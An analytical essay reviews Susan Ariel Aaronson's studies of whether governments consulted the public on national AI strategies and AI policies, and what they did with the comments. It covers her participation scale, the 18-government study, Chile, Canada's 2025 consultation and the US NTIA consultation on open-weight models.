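# Susan Ariel Aaronson on public participation in national AI strategies and AI policy consultations

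## Why Aaronson thinks the public should help make AI policy, and how she measures whether it does

Since the late 2010s, many governments have published national AI strategies, which set out their goals for artificial intelligence and where they will spend public money on it. Some invite the public to comment before they finalize a strategy or a narrower AI policy. Susan Ariel Aaronson studies who comments and what officials do with the comments. She is a research professor of international affairs at George Washington University, where she directs the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub, and a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Canada.

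Aaronson reports this research in three papers. Aaronson and Zable (2023), in *Missing Persons*, checked whether 68 countries and the European Union had consulted the public on their AI strategies, and found that only four governments showed how comments had shaped the text. Aaronson (2025), in *Talking to a Brick Wall*, studied one US request for comment on AI models that anyone can download, and found that the agency in charge barely mentioned the comments in its final report. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared that case with consultations in Australia and Colombia and judged none of the three governments responsive.

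In an earlier study, *Building Trust in AI*, Aaronson (2023) examined whether governments evaluate their own AI initiatives. She reviewed 814 initiatives that 61 countries and the European Union had reported to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. Governments described 48 of the initiatives as evaluated, but Aaronson found only four evaluations, or 0.49 percent of the total. Most of the other entries had no link to an evaluation, and eight linked to ordinary reports. OECD staff who read a draft replied that most of the initiatives dated from 2019 and 2020 and might be too new to evaluate. Aaronson answered that some had started decades ago. She also could find no trace of some public consultations that governments had listed.

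### The argument

Aaronson's case for public participation starts from the opacity of AI systems. They make predictions and recommendations about people, often using those people's own data, but the people affected cannot see how. Aaronson and Zable note that even the designers may not fully understand the process. When a government or company misuses such a system, the harm often falls hardest on already marginalized groups. People who cannot see how a system works have to rely largely on trust in the system and its regulators, and that trust is hard to regain once lost. Officials have their own reasons to earn it, because they want AI for economic growth and national security. Aaronson thinks they can do so by telling people what is at stake, asking for their views, and showing what they did with the answers.

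Aaronson also wants officials to consult the public because of what people may know. Officials rely on academics and business leaders who have developed AI or invested in it, and Aaronson and Moreno point out that these advisers often have a direct interest in whether and how governments regulate it. People who only live with the systems may notice different things. Consultation may also teach people about the rules, which could make them readier to comply, and it lets officials learn when public needs have changed. Aaronson therefore thinks governments should consult widely and respond to what they hear.

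In this argument, "trust" covers trust in AI products, in the rules for AI, and in government at large. People can have one kind without the others. For example, someone might trust a regulator precisely because it keeps a bad product off the market. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, whom Aaronson quotes in *Building Trust in AI*, holds that trust is a relationship between peers, so nobody can properly trust an AI system. Aaronson does not rebut her, but observes that policy makers have decided to build trust in AI regardless, and concedes that "no one knows how to build trust in AI".

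Part of Aaronson's case for public participation doesn't depend on whether it builds trust. She takes her standards from the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), a body for people who run public consultations. Its first principle is that people affected by a decision have a right to be involved in making it. If they have that right, a government has a duty to hear them even if they don't trust it more afterward.

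### Why so few people answer

Aaronson explains low turnout with an argument from the economist Mancur Olson. One person's vote or letter almost never changes what a government does, and learning enough to write a useful letter takes time, so most people sensibly stay ignorant of most public affairs. Olson calls them "rationally ignorant". AI is an easy subject to ignore because it is complicated and opaque.

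The same people will act when an issue affects them directly. The parent of a child with cancer may join the local cancer society, which then speaks to government on the parent's behalf. Aaronson and Zable therefore distinguish between the organised and unorganised public. The organised public consists of people who speak through companies, unions, professional associations and civil society groups such as Human Rights Watch. These groups hire lobbyists, testify to legislatures and sit on advisory bodies. The unorganised public speaks to policy makers only when asked. The two researchers admit that the categories overlap in practice, because an AI expert may also comment as a private citizen, and the name on a comment seldom shows in which role the expert is writing.

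If Olson is right, even a well-advertised consultation will draw a small response, so a low count of comments does not by itself show that the government neglected the public. Officials can also fail, and Aaronson notes that they may lack the will, or any incentive, to turn what they hear into workable policy.

Aaronson and Zable borrow from the World Bank the idea of a vicious circle in which people who distrust their government do not engage with it, the government performs badly without their engagement, and its bad performance lowers trust further. The evidence supports only part of this. *Exploring the Relationship between Trust in Government and Citizen Participation*, an analysis of the World Values Survey, found that people who trust government institutions are more likely to vote and to sign petitions, but attend demonstrations less often. So some distrustful people do take part,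 but in ways that a ministry's online consultation does not record.

### Does consultation build trust?

Aaronson's three papers record what governments did, but none of them measures trust. Where a government did little, Aaronson concludes that it missed an opportunity to build trust. In *Talking to a Brick Wall* she writes that transparency and participation can yield trust in open-source AI, which she calls "a virtuous circle". The two works she cites there are on other subjects. One is an article about Facebook and political participation, and the other is a 2023 experiment on participation and trust in government, in which Jesse Campbell had people react to short written scenarios.

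Other researchers have looked at the link more directly. *Government Openness and Public Trust* (Schmidthuber and colleagues, 2020) compared European countries and found higher trust where governments were more open, partly because people there felt able to take part. That is a correlation, and a government that people already trust may find it easier to open up. *Participatory process, anti-elitism, and legitimacy beliefs in local policy-making* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2026) used an experiment in South Korea, which can avoid this problem, but it studied people's belief in the legitimacy of local policy-making rather than their trust in government. Legitimacy is close to trust, but a person can accept a decision as rightful and still distrust the officials who made it.

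The most striking figures come from Involve, a British charity that promotes public participation and so has an interest in the result. It reports on a climate assembly in Westminster, where residents met to deliberate and make recommendations. The share of members who trusted the council to act on those recommendations rose from 52 to 73 percent, and the share who felt that the council listened to them rose from 27 to 63 percent. These members spent time together working on a task, which is a much more involved experience than typing comments into a government website.

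The evidence gives Aaronson less support for that thinner kind of participation. *The E-Participation Paradox* compared national measures of e-participation, meaning online channels for taking part in government, with citizens' ratings of trust. Trust had not risen with e-participation, and in some cases e-participation had undermined it. A Leiden University study, *What shapes participants' satisfaction and trust?*, found lower average trust among people who had used formal channels of participation, and the lowest among those who had tried several. The study also examined whether such people start procedures because they already distrust the government. In that case distrust would lead to participation rather than result from it, which would conflict with the World Bank's circle, in which distrust keeps people from participating.

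Wang and Van Wart (2007) offer one way to reconcile these findings. In their account, participation builds trust only through officials who behave ethically and services that work. This fits Aaronson's insistence that officials respond to the public, since she never claimed that asking alone is enough. It also makes her premise hard to refute, because whenever a consultation failed to raise trust, she could blame officials for not really listening. A fair test would compare people whose comments got an answer with people whose comments did not, and her papers contain no such comparison.

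A few hundred people comment in a country of many millions, so a consultation can raise trust noticeably only if it impresses people who did not take part. Ardanaz, Otálvaro-Ramírez and Scartascini tested a similar idea in *Does information about citizen participation initiatives increase political trust?*, a survey experiment in Buenos Aires. They told residents about a participatory budget, a scheme that gives citizens a say in public spending, and about what it had produced. The information changed political trust only slightly.

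Aaronson and Moreno cite two OECD figures to show how much governments need to do to earn public trust. On average across OECD countries, 39 percent of people have high or moderately high trust in their national government, according to a survey of 30 countries that the OECD (2024) conducted in October and November 2023. Aaronson and Moreno also cite the OECD as finding that only 32 percent think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation. Both figures describe a sceptical public, but neither shows that more consultation would reduce that scepticism. The second is also a demanding test, because no government can adopt comments that contradict one another. Involve cites a more helpful finding from the OECD's 2024 report, that having a say in decisions is the biggest single factor in whether people trust government. But people who trust their government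 may simply be more willing to believe that it gives them a say.

### How she measures it

Aaronson calls her method a landscape analysis. For a single consultation, she and her colleagues list everyone who commented, sort the commenters into types such as individuals, firms and trade associations according to how they describe themselves, and trace what the government did with the comments. The process interests her more than what the comments argue. Five questions run through all three papers:

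1. When did the government approach the public, and by what means?
2. What background material did it offer to help people comment on an informed basis?
3. Did it try to reach people from many parts of society and give them a way to comment?
4. Who took part?
5. Can it show that it used the feedback?

*Missing Persons* breaks these down into 14 indicators. For the third question, for instance, the researchers checked whether people could take part offline as well as online, and whether officials had tried to include people with disabilities or historically marginalised groups. They relied mostly on what governments publish on the web, supplemented by queries to officials. A "no" therefore means that the researchers found no record, so a ministry that held workshops but didn't document them would look the same as one that held none.

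The answers help place each government on a scale adapted from IAP2's Spectrum of Public Participation. The Spectrum has five levels (inform, consult, involve, collaborate, empower), each with a promise that the organiser makes to the public. At "consult", the organiser promises to tell people how their input influenced the decision. Aaronson and Zable separated this promise from "consult" by adding two levels, "acknowledge" and "respond", between "consult" and "involve". This makes "consult" easier to reach, since a government only has to ask for input, and it shows more exactly where a consultation stopped.

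Suppose a country's digital ministry is writing a national AI strategy. In March it posts a draft with a plain-language guide to AI. Anyone may comment through a web form for six weeks, and 240 people and groups do. In September the ministry publishes the final strategy with an annex that counts the comments and sorts them by topic.

| Level | Test | The invented ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Did the government give people information to help them understand the issue before it published the strategy? | Yes: the draft and the guide |
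| Consult | Did it ask both the organised and the unorganised public for comment? | Yes: anyone could use the form |
| Acknowledge | Did it acknowledge the comments? | Yes: the annex |
| Respond | Did it give feedback on how public input influenced the final strategy? | No: the annex only counts and sorts |
| Involve | Did it work directly with the public throughout the process? | No: the public came in after the draft |
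| Collaborate | Did it work with the public on the initial direction, and show that it built public concerns into its decisions? | No: officials set the direction alone |
| Empower | Did it leave the final decision to the public? | No: the ministry decided |

The ministry could move up a level by adding one paragraph to the annex. Suppose job applicants had complained about automated hiring. If the ministry explained that it had therefore added a duty to tell people when software screens their applications, it would pass "respond". Each test is separate, so if the ministry had sent its form only to companies, unions and charities, it would have failed "consult" but still passed "acknowledge".

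A ministry that considers the applicants' proposal, rejects it and says why is harder to judge. The 2023 test requires feedback on how input influenced the strategy, and a reasoned refusal might or might not qualify. Aaronson and Moreno are stricter, calling governments "responsive" only if they took the comments and changed policy. By that standard, a ministry that considered all 240 comments and published its reasons for rejecting them would rank no higher than one that acknowledged receiving the comments but never read them.

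## National AI strategies: what 18 governments did with public input

Aaronson and Zable started from a data set they had already built. Their research centre at George Washington University tracks how 68 countries and the European Union govern data, and one of its 26 measures is whether a government has an AI strategy. The sample covers every region and a range of incomes, but Aaronson and Zable acknowledge that it is not representative of all countries.

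As of October 2022, 43 of these 69 governments had a national AI strategy. Of those, 18 had tried to consult the public about it and 25 had not. Thirteen of the 18 issued an open invitation to comment, and four gave evidence that comments had shaped the final text. The researchers assessed each of the 18 on 14 indicators, including whether the public had a say at the first stage and whether outsiders could see who had commented.

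Twelve of the 18 governments began with experts from business, professional associations and government, and eight of those twelve then produced a draft or discussion paper. The experts had usually settled what the strategy would cover before anyone else could comment. France left more room than most for public input by inviting people to propose their own courses of action and discuss one another's proposals. Norway simply asked for submissions on the subject, and the responsible minister later met various groups in person.

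People had about a month to respond on average, though some governments gave them two weeks and Brazil gave them nearly three months. Governments consulted people almost entirely through official websites or emailed surveys, which excluded those without internet access. Officials usually provided a draft, a list of themes or other background material, but Aaronson and Zable found that few explained how AI might affect people's daily lives. Ireland, for example, offered only short descriptions of its strategy's objectives. Someone unfamiliar with the subject would have struggled to comment usefully on them.

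### Who answered

For five governments (India, Italy, Jordan, Peru and Poland), the researchers found no figures at all. Türkiye reported 206 interviews and two workshops, mostly with officials, academics and companies. The other twelve had these responses:

| Country | Responses | Who responded, where known |
|---|---|---|
| France | 2,407 contributions from 1,639 participants | Many names incomplete |
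| Brazil | About 1,000 contributions | 31 commenters, 13% of them unaffiliated individuals |
| United Kingdom | 413 survey responses | 44% industry, 32% academia, 15% public sector |
| Chile | 209 | 86% individuals |
| Malaysia | 173 survey responses | 45% industry, 38% government, 14% academia |
| Ireland | 92 | 14% of the 85 survey respondents were from the general public |
| Australia | 90 submissions | Not published |
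| Germany | 88 | Organisations only |
| Indonesia | 57 | Names only |
| Norway | 51 | 4% unaffiliated individuals |
| United States | 46 | 9% unaffiliated individuals |
| Uruguay | 28 comments | Website taken down |

Some governments counted comments and others counted people, so the table gives only a rough ranking. The numbers are still tiny, with about four unaffiliated individuals in the United States and two in Norway.

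Part of the explanation is what each government asked about. The US document is a plan for federal research and development, which few people outside laboratories and technology companies would have had reason to read. The British figure comes from a survey of the "AI ecosystem" by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. A survey with that name was likely to attract people who already worked in the field.

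Aaronson and Zable conclude that the people who commented generally knew about AI and that the general public barely took part. Elsewhere they say more cautiously that the published information does not show whether commenters came mainly from the organised or the unorganised public. The caution is justified, because another study of the Brazilian consultation found something very different. In *Artificial Intelligence and Participation in Latin America*, Hernández, Canales and de Souza (2022) examined Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay for Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights organisation. They counted 972 contributions in Brazil, close to Aaronson and Zable's figure, but attributed them to 110 participants, of whom 68 were individuals. That is 62 percent, compared with 13 percent in the table above.

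The higher figure does not prove that ordinary Brazilians took part, because a person who gives no affiliation may be a lawyer or an engineer with a professional interest in AI. Of the 68 individuals, 57 were men and 11 were women, which does not suggest a cross-section of the country. The gap between 13 and 62 percent is too wide to say with confidence who commented in Brazil.

### What Chile did differently

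Chile was the only government to reach "involve" on the adapted spectrum, the level at which officials work directly with the public throughout the process. It announced in August 2019 that it would write an AI policy and set up one committee of experts and another of ministries. It then published a preliminary index of topics for people to discuss before it had a draft.

The discussions took place in the first half of 2020. According to Hernández and colleagues, about 400 people attended 69 regional working groups, and another 1,300 joined 70 meetings organised by participants. There were also 15 themed online sessions. More than 8,000 people took part in total, so most must have attended these sessions, where each person has less chance to speak. The government had planned more meetings in person, but the pandemic forced all but the first two regional meetings online.

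On 15 December 2020 the science ministry published a draft and took comments through an online form for six weeks. It received 209 responses, 180 from individuals and 29 from organisations. The final policy appeared in October 2021, along with a report on the consultation. Aaronson and Zable found that officials had reworded some objectives and added others in response to the comments, including new work on regulating personal data. The ministry also posted most of its records on GitHub, a site where programmers share files, and they were still there in August 2023.

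Hernández and colleagues judged Chile much less favourably, giving it no positive mark for accountability and traceability, although they cite the same ministry report. Chile had published the comments, but it did not explain why it accepted some and rejected others, and nobody could trace changes in the policy to the comments that prompted them. An organisation that had asked for stronger protection of personal data thought the policy treated the matter superficially. One participant complained that the consultation form contained leading questions.

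These two assessments are compatible, since a ministry can add an objective in response to public comments without showing whose comments influenced the strategy, or why. The Latin American study relied partly on a few participants in each country, so its satisfaction ratings are weak evidence. Its point about traceability is stronger because anyone can check it against the ministry's documents. It also reveals a weakness in the "respond" test, which a government can pass by describing some changes without mentioning any of the suggestions it rejected.

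Uruguay did better on this point. In April 2019 it asked for comments on general principles, and in May it published a draft strategy for six more weeks of comment. Officials promised to publish the comments and give reasons for any they did not use. Aaronson and Zable report that an official replied to each comment on the consultation website, describing how the government would incorporate it. The participants Hernández and colleagues consulted were highly satisfied, though they would have liked a real exchange with officials. However, Uruguay received only 28 comments, and the strategy covered only the government's own use of AI. A ministry with thousands of comments could not easily reply to each one.

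### The governments that fell short

Seven of the 18 governments did not even reach the "inform" level. India, Indonesia, Jordan and Peru asked for comments only after they had released their strategies, so a comment could at best influence a later version. In some cases that was a real possibility, since Peru's strategy calls for an update every two years and Indonesia was still accepting comments on its website in January 2023.

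Norway failed because it gave people no information when it asked for their views. The researchers could not verify whether people in Malaysia and Türkiye had received any information beforehand, so these two of the seven may have done more than their scores reflect.

Germany sought comments from organisations but gave individual members of the public no way to take part, so it failed the "consult" criterion. More than half of the 88 responses came from the private sector, and another 27 percent came from professional organisations. Yet Germany is one of the four governments that Aaronson and Zable credit with responding to comments.

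No government reached the "collaborate" level, which would have required it to work with the public on the strategy's initial direction. Chile came closest, but its officials and experts had drawn up the list of topics before they asked anyone else.

### Checking the count

According to the paper's summary, four of the 13 governments with open invitations showed that comments mattered. One of the four, Germany, is not among the 13, so the correct number is three. The evidence for Germany is also weak. Aaronson and Zable concede that the German government never explicitly said how it used the comments, and they infer some influence from how much space its strategy gives to summarising them. They do not make the same inference for France or Malaysia, whose strategies also summarised or referred to comments. If they treated Germany the same way, only Chile, the United States and Uruguay would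 remain.

The researchers classify a consultation as informal if the government sought comments only after publishing its strategy. By that definition, Jordan and Peru held informal consultations, but the researchers list both among the 13 governments that held formal ones. Without them, the list has 11 governments.

American officials said that in response to feedback they had added a strategy to expand partnerships between government and the private sector. Businesses and professional associations had supplied two-thirds of the 46 responses. This is evidence that the government listened, but mainly to groups that already have other ways to reach it.

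The scores depend on what was online, so some governments probably look worse than they were. Uruguay took down its consultation website while Aaronson and Zable were studying it. Indonesia, Ireland and Türkiye claimed in their strategies to have held workshops or similar events, but the researchers found no other mention of them. Chile scored high partly because it kept good records.

The rule that a strategy must be a single authoritative document also affects the result, because it excluded Colombia, which had spread its AI policy over several. Hernández and colleagues included Colombia and found that the president's office had published a spreadsheet with a response to each comment. The first draft of Colombia's ethical framework for AI had received 309 comments from 31 participants. Many replies said only that a task force or expert council might consider the point, and participants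 could not tell whether their comments had changed later drafts. Still, if replying to every comment helped Uruguay pass, there is at least an arguable case for passing Colombia too. Dropping Germany and adding Colombia would leave the total at four.

The paper's details are less certain than its main finding, which still holds. Very few governments showed that public comments had changed their AI strategies. The paper cannot show how the public would respond today, because its cut-off came a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when most people had never knowingly used an AI system that could hold a conversation. If people ignored these consultations because AI seemed remote from their lives, later ones should have drawn a larger response.

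### Canada's consultation of 2025

More than 11,300 people and organisations responded when Canada's federal government asked for views on a new AI strategy in October 2025. That is roughly one response for every 3,700 Canadians, compared with one for every seven million Americans in the US consultation. One case is not enough to conclude that ChatGPT caused the higher response rate, especially as the Canadian strategy covered far more than research, but it does show that a national AI strategy can attract thousands of comments.

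Canada is not among the 18 governments in the 2023 study, and Aaronson's three papers all predate Canada's new strategy. Her five questions can still be applied to the Canadian consultation, but the answers that follow are not her findings.

Canada got one part of the timing right by asking for public input before it published a draft. *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), the official summary by the federal innovation department (ISED), lists 26 open questions under eight headings. People had 30 days to answer them. Meanwhile, a task force of 28 experts prepared its own recommendations.

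The summary mentions no background guide for the public, and some of the questions were hard to answer without one. One was how much computing capacity for AI Canada would need under its own control, and in what formats. Another was what support would help Canadian AI companies "own the podium". This presupposes that the government should support them, which members of the public might have wanted to dispute.

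The effort to reach a broad public drew the most criticism. Scassa argues in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that short deadlines favour people with time and resources. The task force was supposed to report within a month, but its reports appeared only in February 2026, while the public got no extension. The task force at first had no Black members, and the government added a Black law student after Black scholars protested. A group of civil society organisations and individuals announced a boycott, calling the survey biased towards particular outcomes, and set up a rival "People's Consultation". Some of the government's best-organised critics are therefore probably missing from the 11,300.

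Eighty-three percent of respondents said they were answering as individuals, and 52 percent called themselves "interested Canadians". Of the 18 earlier consultations, only Chile's has a comparable recorded share of individuals. The other details are incomplete. Only 1,860 respondents named the sector they worked in, and 35 percent of those chose information technology. About 3,100 gave their organisation's location, and 7.6 percent of those were in Quebec, which has more than a fifth of Canada's population.

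ISED reports that it used large language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to sort some 64,600 answers by theme and sentiment. Staff checked the work at several stages and required at least 90 percent of answers to be in the right category. Parts of the published summary came directly from the models. The department called the result "thorough" and "unbiased", and said the method had saved months.

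The summary does not show how many people held each view. For *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*, journalists at the technology news site BetaKit searched the submissions for keywords. They found language about AI's economic benefits in 35.6 percent of entries and about its harms in 34.6 percent. Productivity, which features prominently in the official summary, came up in 21 percent, fewer than the 27 percent that mentioned environmental harm. Keyword searches are imprecise, since someone who writes "privacy" may be worried about it or may think the worry is overblown, but others can at least check the numbers. The minister's office did not tell BetaKit how the department had weighted the responses.

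Scassa noticed that the summary reported respondents' calls for "meaningful regulation" and "strict liability laws", but its concluding section mainly listed softer tools such as certification standards and literacy programmes. She thought this consensus was convenient, since it was close to where the government was probably heading anyway. But she credited the department with publishing the raw submissions and the task force reports, which allowed outsiders to challenge its account without waiting for a freedom of information request.

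The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) launched the strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June. ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) mentions the consultation only in the opening message from the AI minister, Evan Solomon. He cites the 11,000 submissions and writes that the strategy "reflects their voices, their concerns, and their ambitions", but he does not name any change that resulted from them.

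Some of the strategy matches what people asked for, including its promises of free AI training for all Canadians and a certification scheme for trustworthy AI products. But the task force had recommended similar measures, and the government had listed trust and skills among its priorities before anyone submitted a comment. Respondents also wanted strict liability laws, and they wanted AI companies to get creators' consent and pay them before using their work. The strategy promises neither and gives no reason. On the adapted spectrum, Canada meets the criteria for "consult" and "acknowledge" but not for "respond", the same result as the United Kingdom with its 413 survey responses.

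## The US consultation on open AI models

In *Talking to a Brick Wall*, Aaronson examined a consultation in which one US agency asked the public what the government should do about AI models that anyone can download. This was a simpler case than a national AI strategy, which covers so many subjects that it is hard to trace the effect of any one comment.

### What the agency asked

Training an AI model produces a large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model responds. Some developers keep the weights private and let people use the model only through a website or a paid connection. Others, such as Meta, have published the weights of some of their models. Small companies and universities can then adapt a model that they could not afford to train, and a hospital can run it without sending patients' data to anyone else. But once people have copied the weights, the developer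 cannot withdraw them or see how people use them. Users can also remove the model's safety features. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that resulted from the consultation, cites researchers who did this to one of Meta's models for less than $200.

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Among other things, it instructed the Commerce Department to consult companies, academics, civil society and "other stakeholders" on the risks and benefits of publishing the weights of powerful models, and then to send the president a report with recommendations. The task went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that advises the president on communications and information policy.

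NTIA published its request for comment on 26 February 2024 and gave people until 27 March to reply. The Department of Commerce announced the main topics, which included how the risks of open and closed models compared and whether the government should support or restrict open models. The request had nine main questions, or 52 with their sub-questions. Some were technical, such as a request to estimate how long open models take to match the performance of closed ones.

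Aaronson found that most people answered only one or two questions and that some seemed confused by them. Databricks, a software company, was one of the few to answer them all. She contradicts herself about the background material. In her findings, she says it was not clear or interesting enough for the broader public, but in her conclusion she writes that NTIA gave participants the information they needed. The confused replies fit the first judgement better.

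NTIA (2024) released its report on 30 July. The agency concluded that there was too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

### Who answered

NTIA received 332 comments. Aaronson removed the duplicates and sorted the remaining 326 by how the commenters described themselves:

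| Type of commenter | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 241 | 74% |
| Firms | 30 | 9% |
| Think tanks and research groups | 25 | 8% |
| Non-profits and charities | 17 | 5% |
| Business or trade associations | 9 | 3% |
| Other | 4 | 1% |

The consultation on open models drew comments from 241 unaffiliated individuals, compared with only about four in the consultation on the US research plan that Aaronson and Zable had studied. But Aaronson thinks most of the 241 had a direct stake in the subject, for instance as computer scientists, engineers or artists. Very few wrote simply as consumers. She could not fully check this, because 81 of the individuals, or 34 percent, commented anonymously, and only some of those mentioned their occupation.

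Most commenters favoured open models, though many also described risks. The general public may have leaned against open models. Aaronson cites a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people, in which 23 percent supported open-sourcing powerful AI models, 47 percent opposed it and 30 percent did not know. The question summarised the arguments on both sides, including the fear that someone could use an open model to build biological weapons, and this wording may have influenced the answers. The difference between the poll and the comments is still the best evidence for her claim that the commenters were not a representative sample.

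Organisations had more varied views. OpenAI argued there was room for both open and closed models. It had published the weights of some of its own models, but wrote that keeping others closed had allowed it to reduce risks it discovered after release. The Consumer Technology Association thought the benefits of open weights outweighed the added risks. Engine, a non-profit that speaks for start-ups, wanted regulation to depend on how people use a model, not on whether its weights are open.

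### How widely NTIA advertised the request

In her summary, Aaronson faults NTIA for not making "an extensive effort to get a diversity of responses", but her findings leave open whether it did. She found no evidence that NTIA had held round tables or worked with more than two outside groups. However, NTIA did not have to publish a record of every meeting, so she "cannot say" whether it made a significant effort.

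A narrower criticism would be fair. Alan Davidson, then the head of NTIA, promoted the consultation in two speeches before it closed. He gave the first in December 2023 to the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, more than two months before NTIA published its questions. He gave the second on 21 March at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a foreign policy think tank, six days before the deadline. NTIA's report mentions "two public events" with policy and technology experts, which may be these speeches.

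People could reply online, by post or by phone, but only if they knew about the request. The audiences for Davidson's speeches already followed technology policy, and Aaronson found no sign that NTIA approached anyone who did not.

### What NTIA did with the comments

Aaronson's more serious charge is that NTIA ignored what people told it. In her summary, she writes that the agency did not respond to the comments and that its report did not include "any details about the public response". Elsewhere in the paper, she says only that the report "barely referred" to the comments. The report did include some details, and the claim that it barely referred to the comments is true only of its main text.

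NTIA states near the start of the report that it based its findings "in large part" on the comments and its other outreach. The main text mentions commenters in only a few places, but the endnotes quote many of them at length. Endnotes 20 to 198 alone cite about 50 commenters roughly 100 times.

NTIA assessed open models by their "marginal" risk, meaning the danger they add beyond that of closed models or other existing tools such as search engines. It reports that commenters generally agreed with this approach, and quotes 17 of them in an endnote. Another endnote gives commenters' conflicting estimates of how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. The Center for AI Policy put the gap at about a year and a half. Stability AI, which publishes open models, pointed to recent cases of eight and ten months, and Meta thought no general estimate was possible. NTIA recommended that the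 government track this gap, because restrictions work best before a dangerous capability reaches an open model.

NTIA answered at least one commenter's argument. OpenAI had written that it could disrupt state-backed hackers misusing its models only because it had not published the weights. NTIA observed that these hackers had used closed models, which suggested that adversaries might do so even when open ones were available.

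It is harder to show that the comments changed NTIA's mind. In his speech at CSIS, Davidson said the agency had "already learned" the importance of marginal risk. Aaronson treats this as the only evidence that NTIA considered the feedback. But the Commerce Department had already asked people in its announcement to compare open models with closed ones, so commenters may have confirmed the approach rather than suggested it. NTIA's main recommendation also matched what most commenters wanted, but the agency might have made it without their comments.

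The report does not summarise the comments, count how many people held each view, or list the proposals that NTIA rejected. Only three of the roughly 50 commenters in the endnotes are individuals cited by name, although 241 individuals wrote in. Organisations sent about 85 comments, and the endnotes cite around half of them. This does not prove bias, since organisations may have sent longer comments with more evidence. But most individuals would have found no trace of their comments in the report, though it includes several passages from Mozilla's. Aaronson's charge is therefore much stronger for the unorganised public than for commenters as a whole.

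Aaronson concludes that NTIA informed and consulted its "traditional constituents" but did little to involve anyone. She uses IAP2's original scale here. If she is right that NTIA failed to show how the comments influenced its report, it would not have fully met even that scale's standard for "consult". On her adapted scale, NTIA passes "acknowledge", and its claim to "respond" is at least as good as Germany's.

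Aaronson tried to ask NTIA why it had not summarised the comments. In August 2024 she wrote to the official named in the request as its contact. He was about to go on holiday and suggested that she get in touch later, but he did not answer her repeated emails. On 26 September she contacted Davidson, who replied immediately and helped set up a discussion with his staff for 4 October. Two days before the discussion, she asked to interview the staff about the consultation, and NTIA cancelled the meeting. She likens both her experience and the commenters' to talking to a brick wall. Her experience shows that NTIA was unwilling to explain itself to a researcher, but it is weak evidence of how officials had treated the comments months earlier.

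### What the law required

US law requires agencies to answer comments in some circumstances, but it did not require this in the consultation on open AI models. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to issue a binding regulation must usually publish a proposed rule, invite comments, consider them and explain the basis for the final rule. Courts interpret this as a duty to respond to significant comments, which the Supreme Court restated in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* in 2015. Broadly, a comment is significant if it raises a point that could change the rule, for example by showing that the agency relied on a faulty estimate. If the agency ignores such a point, people harmed by the rule can sue, and a court may strike it down.

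An agency that requests comments without proposing a rule has no duty to answer them. In its request, NTIA (2024) told the public that it would use the responses for a report to the president. That report made non-binding recommendations. The executive order required NTIA to consult people and write the report, but not to answer their comments.

Aaronson criticizes NTIA for falling short of good practice, not for breaking the law, but she never explains the distinction, so readers could easily assume that NTIA had neglected a legal obligation. Good practice matters more when there is no legal duty, because commenters who felt ignored could not go to court and had to depend on the agency's goodwill.

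In one respect, the rule-making standard is fairer than Aaronson and Moreno's test of responsiveness, which requires a change of policy. An agency can reject every comment and still comply with the Act, as long as it gives adequate reasons for rejecting the significant ones. It does not have to count votes or reply to people who merely state a preference. Several individuals sent NTIA vague remarks, tweets or artwork, and NTIA could have left most of these unanswered even if it had been writing a regulation.

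### Two other US consultations

*Talking to a Brick Wall* examines only this consultation, although its subtitle, "The US Government's Response to Public Comments on AI", is broader. It does not discuss two larger consultations, so the comparisons with them below are not Aaronson's.

NTIA ran the first of these itself, asking in April 2023 what policies could support audits, certifications and other ways to check that AI systems work as their makers claim. NTIA (2023) reported roughly 1,447 written comments, more than four times as many as it later received on open weights. Its March 2024 report includes a chapter, *Requisites for AI Accountability* (NTIA, 2024), on where commenters agreed.

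The chapter has ten headings, under which NTIA describes views that many commenters shared and adds its own reflections. Commenters said that lack of access to AI system components was one of the main barriers to holding developers accountable. Many also wanted different rules for different sectors, such as health and education. NTIA notes that most of the shared views are consistent with its recommendations. The overview mentions "significant disagreements" but concentrates on the points of agreement, so people learn less from it about why their ideas failed than about why others succeeded.

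It is nevertheless the kind of summary that Aaronson looked for in the open-weights report and did not find. NTIA had published it four months earlier in the accountability report, so the agency knew how to write one. It may have had less time for the open-weights report, which appeared four months after comments closed, whereas the accountability report took about nine months.

The other consultation came from the White House. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025 and ordered a new AI Action Plan within 180 days. The White House took comments until 15 March and published them all. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a technology policy think tank, used AI to analyse them. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) counted 10,068 submissions, of which 9,313, or about 93 percent, came from individuals.

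About 40 percent of those individuals were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym. The 34 percent in the NTIA consultation, which Aaronson had called "extremely large", now looks fairly ordinary for a US consultation on AI. Around 95 percent of the individual submissions concerned AI and copyright, and many focused on the effects on artists. This fits Olson's argument that people take part when an issue affects them directly.

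IFP classed more than 90 percent of the individual submissions as very short and "non-substantive", and drew its 4,784 policy recommendations from 721 submissions by organisations. That makes sense for a database of detailed proposals, but an artist who writes two sentences asking the government to stop AI companies from using her work without permission has still stated a clear preference.

The International Association of Privacy Professionals compared the final plan of July 2025 with the 755 submissions from organisations and academics. It found that the plan reflected three of their main themes: training people to use AI, building data centres and energy infrastructure, and cooperation between government and business. The plan also went beyond what most of them had asked for. For example, the White House made opposing "woke AI" a priority, which few organisations had done. In the plan,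 it also told federal agencies to consider withholding some AI funding from states whose AI rules might make that funding less effective.

The plan omitted guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law, and safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, all of which were common requests. Even some organisations that shared the administration's enthusiasm for rapid development had seen a need for safeguards.

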